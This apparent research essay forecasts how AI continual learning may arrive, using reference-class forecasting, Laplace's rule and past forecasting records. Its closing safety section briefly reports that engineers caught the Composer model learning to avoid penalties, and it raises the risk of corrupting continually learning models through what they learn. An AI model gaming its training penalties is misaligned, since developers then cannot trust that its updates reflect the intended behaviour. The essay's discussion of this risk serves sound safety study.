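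The transformer gives some support to both positions. Yudkowsky's side can point out that it was a single design published in one paper, and that Gundlach and colleagues estimate it accounts for most of the gain in efficiency up to 2023. But its advantage grew with computing power, and it took years of further work to turn it into a useful assistant, which fits Christiano's view.

The product model also assumes that the list of abilities is complete. If a fifth ability is needed and stands at 0.2, the jump from 0.07 to 0.66 becomes one from 0.015 to 0.13. Patel expects that after progress on continual learning, people will find that they also need something else. He once thought that general understanding, in-context learning or reasoning might each be enough, and models have since gained all three. His guest Schulman describes the same cycle on a smaller scale, in which a new model amazes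 people but starts to feel dumb after a month of use because they have found its weak points.

A simple product of abilities also ignores that people can make up for a missing one. An employee who remembers a client's preferences and corrects the model's drafts does the learning that the model can't. The model is therefore valuable long before it can learn, and gaining that ability adds less value than it otherwise would. The jump in value shrinks most in jobs where people can check the work quickly, and least where they would have to supervise every step.

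For continual learning, Christiano's reply depends on whether today's notes, skill files and frequent retraining are poor versions of the missing ability or substitutes for it. If they are poor versions, the ability is already improving and companies have good reason to keep improving it. But if Byrnes is right that notes can't produce new understanding, better notes may bring a model no closer to learning as a person does, and its ability to form new understanding could stay near zero until someone finds the right method. Composer is evidence for a middle position. It puts lessons from real use into a model's weights, which Byrnes and Patel say matters. It does so inefficiently and for only one kind of work, as an early, inferior version of the ability would.

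## What forecast for continual learning does the record support?

Byrnes and Lambert look at the same models and expect different things, and more argument about how learning works may not settle their disagreement. Forecasters can instead use reference-class forecasting, in which they set aside the details of a case and base their forecast on how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Reasoning, long context, tool use and multimodality are the obvious reference class for continual learning, though a very small one.

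### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a version of the method to correct a common mistake. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel knows something about its author and plot, and something about how novels of that type usually sell. People rely on the first kind of information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect the second. The same habit makes plans too optimistic. Builders finish on time only if nothing goes wrong. Each possible delay may be unlikely, but if ten independent problems each have a 10 per cent chance of delaying them, the chance of finishing on time is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

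*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps: find a class of similar past projects, work out how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. Railway projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, so a planner with an estimate of £100 million should expect to pay about £145 million, before considering anything particular to the route.

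He also retells a story from Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how similar teams had fared from the same stage. About 40 per cent had given up, and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to produce a curriculum that schools rarely used. The expert had made both forecasts, and the one based on past cases was far more accurate.

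The method's main weakness is that the forecast depends on which class the planner chooses. A railway bridge is both a rail project and a bridge. Bridges and tunnels overrun by only 33.8 per cent on average, so the planner's £100 million becomes £134 million if the project is classed as a bridge, rather than £145 million if it is classed as rail. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects several interpretations of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency.

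New technologies make the choice harder, because past examples may be too different to compare. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as a problem with hardly any relevant past cases, where an expert has to rely on the details of the problem itself. Continual learning may be another. As a partial remedy, Kahneman and Tversky suggested predicting a quantity that can be compared across very different projects. For example, the percentage by which a project exceeds its budget can be compared between a drug and an aircraft, even though their development costs are hard to compare. For missing ingredients, forecasters could predict the time from first product to human baseline, or whether the ability will arrive in a single event.

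### The four earlier cases

| Ingredient | First demonstration | First general product | Human baseline reached | Where models still fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Algebra problems, 2017 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, September 2024 | Work with no automatic check |
| Long context | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, spring 2024 | One learner of Kalamang, 2024, in one direction | Combining many parts of a long input |
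| Tool use | WebGPT, December 2021 | Search chatbots, from December 2022 | Students on OSWorld, February 2026 | Tasks that take hours, and succeeding every time |
| Images and sound | Flamingo, April 2022 | GPT-4 in Bing, July 2023 | Weakest students on MMMU, September 2024 | Counting, tracing lines, judging distance |
| Continual learning | In parts only | ChatGPT's memory, 2024 (stored notes) | None | Learning a whole job from one user |

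The time from demonstration to product ranged from a few months for long context to about six years for reasoning. Models then reached the human baseline within a year of the first product for long context, 14 months for images, 18 months for reasoning and 38 months for tool use. These baselines mostly come from short tests, and models reached them well before they could do the related work reliably.

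None of the four abilities arrived in a single event, if that means one release that takes an ability from barely usable to dependable. Reasoning comes closest on test scores, but o1's lead over the earlier trend was worth less than a year of progress, and most of the later gain came from a faster rate of improvement. Long context's demonstration, first product and human baseline all fall in 2024, so it looks more abrupt on dates alone, but models took about two more years to use a million tokens reliably. Under a looser definition, reasoning, long context or both could fairly count as single events.

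### One chance in six

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate a probability from very few cases. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* cases, his rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next one at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If none of the four ingredients counts as having arrived in a single event, the chance that continual learning will do so is 1/6, or 17 per cent. If reasoning counts as a single event, the chance rises to 2/6, or one in three.

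The rule assumes at the start that every underlying rate *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A rate of *p* would produce four cases without a single event with probability (1 − *p*)^4, so high rates lose most of their weight after four such cases. The average of *p* under the new weights is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^4 d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^4 d*p* = (1/30) / (1/5) = 1/6,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Under the same weights, there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent. If reasoning counts as a single event, that upper limit rises to about 66 per cent. Four cases can't rule out much.

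The starting assumption matters about as much as the evidence. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half, which is higher than even AI Impacts' deliberately jump-heavy collection would suggest. Another common starting assumption, which gives extra weight to rates close to 0 or 1, gives a chance of one in ten from the same four cases. In 2021 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, applied Laplace's rule to the arrival of human-level AI and found "severe problems" with the calculation. He replaced it with a family of rules that includes Laplace's, and used common sense and several reference classes to choose among them.

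### Shared causes

Laplace's rule treats the cases as independent, but these four depended on one another. Long chains of thought need long context windows, and reasoning training helped models use long inputs. Agents that work from screenshots need image input. Long web searches worked poorly until developers trained models on them with reinforcement learning. All four also relied on the transformer and fast-growing budgets, so together they may carry no more information than two independent cases would.

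The table shows how much the result depends on the counting.

| Way of counting | Single events | Cases | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and sound split into five abilities | 0 | 8 | 10% |
| Four ingredients | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| Four ingredients treated as two independent cases | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Reasoning counts as a single event | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Reasoning and long context both count | 2 | 4 | 50% |

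The companies that developed the earlier capabilities are working on continual learning with the same methods and money, which gives some further reason to expect it to follow the same course. That reason no longer holds if Byrnes is right that those methods can't produce new understanding.

### The ingredients that never quite arrived

The four ingredients are in the class only because they arrived. The curriculum expert's second forecast was useful partly because he remembered the teams that had given up, and so accounted for a 40 per cent chance of failure. A class of missing ingredients should likewise include abilities that people have long wanted but still have only in part.

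Resistance to adversarial examples is one. Researchers have known since 2013 that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a network misidentify it. Nine years later, the best defended network still classified only 66.6 per cent of altered pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify almost all of the unaltered pictures correctly.

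Researchers have worked on avoiding catastrophic forgetting since 1989. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) write that various techniques reduce forgetting but that the field has lacked a theory of when and why networks fail. They try to supply one for deep, wide networks. The goal itself may be part of the difficulty. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) point out that much of this research rests on the often unstated assumption that a lifelong learner should come close to a model trained on all its tasks together. An assistant that is allowed to forget what it no longer needs faces an easier problem, so 37 years of partial success may make the practical task look harder than it is.

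Leaving out the slow cases probably makes arrivals look more gradual than they are. Abilities that improve with larger budgets and steady engineering tend to arrive while budgets are growing fast, so they get counted. An ability that depends on an unknown idea isn't counted until someone has the idea, and it may then arrive abruptly. If single discoveries eventually solve both adversarial examples and forgetting, two of the six arrivals will count as abrupt, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/8 for an abrupt arrival. If both problems fade gradually, the probability is 1/8.

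Continual learning belongs partly with the fast cases and partly with the slow ones. Writing notes and reading them back builds on long context and tool use, while changing a general model's weights without losing old abilities is a problem researchers have worked on since 1989. A forecast for one part may therefore be badly wrong for the other.

A fairer reference class would start from a list written before the outcomes were known. Aschenbrenner's 2024 list is one example, though a single list of four missing abilities proves little. Long thinking about a hard problem arrived within months, with o1, and models have since matched people at using a computer on short tasks. The two abilities still missing, long-term memory and background knowledge of a company, are both parts of continual learning, and today's models have them mainly as stored notes.

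### Combining the record with the arguments

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to ignore the details of a case. They recommended a forecast between the class average and the forecaster's own estimate, and closer to the average when outcomes of that kind are hard to predict. In symbols,

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average),

where *r* is 0 if outcomes are unpredictable and 1 if they are perfectly predictable. They had quantities such as book sales in mind, but the formula also works as a rough guide for probabilities.

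If the class average is 17 per cent and *r* is 0.3, someone whom the missing-piece argument has persuaded that a single event is 60 per cent likely would move to 30 per cent, and a sceptic who says 5 per cent would move to 13 per cent. The 0.3 is a judgement, but a much higher value would be hard to defend because arguments about AI's limits have so often been wrong. A reasonable range for a single event seems to be between one in six and one in three, although defensible ways of counting give figures from one in ten to one half.

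Continual learning is more likely to arrive as a series of partial products, possibly followed by a method that speeds up progress. Some people who expect a breakthrough expect something similar. *Perspectives on continual learning*, the fifth essay in the 2026 LessWrong series, quotes an October 2025 article arguing that lasting memory needs a breakthrough, but perhaps only "an o1-preview moment". If o1 is a guide, such a moment would bring a small initial improvement and then faster progress.

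### Did gradual progress make arrival predictable?

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI tests over the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had helped to create. The best score at the time was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by June 2025. On 30 June 2022 Google published a score of 50.3 per cent for its Minerva model, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

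Yet Minerva's result came from combining techniques that each built on earlier work, not from one great discovery. PaLM, its base model, scored below the forecast on its own, and Google got the rest from further training on technical text and from majority voting. A forecaster would have had to foresee how well these would work together, which is why progress can surprise almost everyone even when its parts look gradual afterwards.

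The forecasters had also been too confident. On MATH and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the results fell outside the ranges they considered 90 per cent likely. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) adds that he and the experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress. A better reference class might have helped. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the test's publication, so large early gains on a new test had a precedent.

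A larger tournament the following year had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 169 forecasters, made up of experts in the relevant subjects and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions). The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to events that later happened.

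| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The participants expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, though the Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities. That rule is of little use for forecasting continual learning, which has no long-running score to extend.

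Forecasting over a few months has also been hard. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January for the whole year. By early March, the predicted length of software tasks that models could complete already looked clearly too low.

Not every forecast was too cautious. Steinhardt's forecasters expected 70.4 per cent on altered CIFAR-10 pictures in 2022, but the result was the 66.6 per cent mentioned above. The same forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, overestimated it on one of the slow problems. This is only one case, but it suggests that forecasters should not automatically move every AI prediction to an earlier date.

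### Predictions with dates

Several people have committed themselves to dates for continual learning.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 that AI learns any white-collar job as a person does |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade to fix the weaknesses of agents, including this one |
| Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
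| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | A first release in 2026, and human level after another 5 to 10 years |
| Zvi | February 2026 | Solved mainly through skills and context, and clearly so within the year |

Douglas's prediction has not come true in its ordinary sense. In May 2026, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* described language models as still weakest at using past learning, and Luo and colleagues found severe forgetting that July. Transformer quotes a stricter standard from Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject. He says a system that learned at a human level would gather its own training data from new experience, identify the problem it faced, and take in new information without overwriting the old. No product does all of this. Composer gathers data from real use, but engineers decide what counts as a good result.

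Douglas did not define "satisfying", and some users are satisfied with less. *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 searched his old projects before starting a new one, found a problem with a data set from two months earlier, and allowed for it in the new plan. Ball saw this as a kind of learning on the job that needed no new architecture. If this kind of learning is enough, Zvi and Douglas both have a reasonable argument, but neither Ball's example nor a skill file shows that a model can learn a whole job.

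Patel's first prediction, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was that labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that counted as progress. Composer's frequent updates count as progress, but Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning, and Patel was writing about the leading model companies. On this evidence, the prediction is at best partly right.

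Patel's second prediction puts human-level continual learning five to ten years away, between about 2031 and 2036, which is compatible with the record. He means a system that learns any office job as well as a person does, and by a comparable standard none of the four earlier capabilities has fully arrived. Models still complete fewer than half of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0, for example, about four years after the first search chatbots. The record therefore doesn't show how long a complete arrival takes. None of the four took much more than three years to go from a general product to a human baseline, but those baselines were on short tests, which are far less demanding than learning any office job.

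Other forecasts show little agreement. A small play-money market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, gave a 40 per cent chance in September 2025. Its rules required a major conceptual advance that applied to general language models, and ruled out gains from scaling alone. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a survey of AI safety researchers in which five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50 per cent. The seven answers spanned 70 percentage points. One respondent who said 40 per cent would have said about 65 per cent for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. The history of reasoning, long context, tool use and multimodality gives good reason to forecast prototypes and widespread use separately.

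### How much warning would safety researchers get?

Chan (2025) points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many methods of evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) assume a single model that stays the same. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

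If continual learning arrives gradually, researchers can study weak versions first. Engineers caught Composer learning to avoid penalties while it was still a coding model that gained modestly from its updates. Everyone in the survey expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through what it learns, and researchers can already test for this weakness in narrow products.

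An abrupt arrival would leave less time to prepare. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods which update weights may be closer than most people assume, with serious consequences for safety research that assumes frozen weights. The history of reasoning models suggests how short that time could be. OpenAI released the full o1 three months after the preview, and less than seven weeks later DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method.

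Gradual arrival is also risky because there may be no obvious date on which to repeat the tests. One survey respondent suspected that AI companies were already closer to continual learning than outsiders imagined, since their internal agents might share a great deal through code and skill files. Researchers who waited for an announcement could miss that progress. Testing after every update, as Cursor does, would remove the need to wait, but it would find only the problems that the tests cover.
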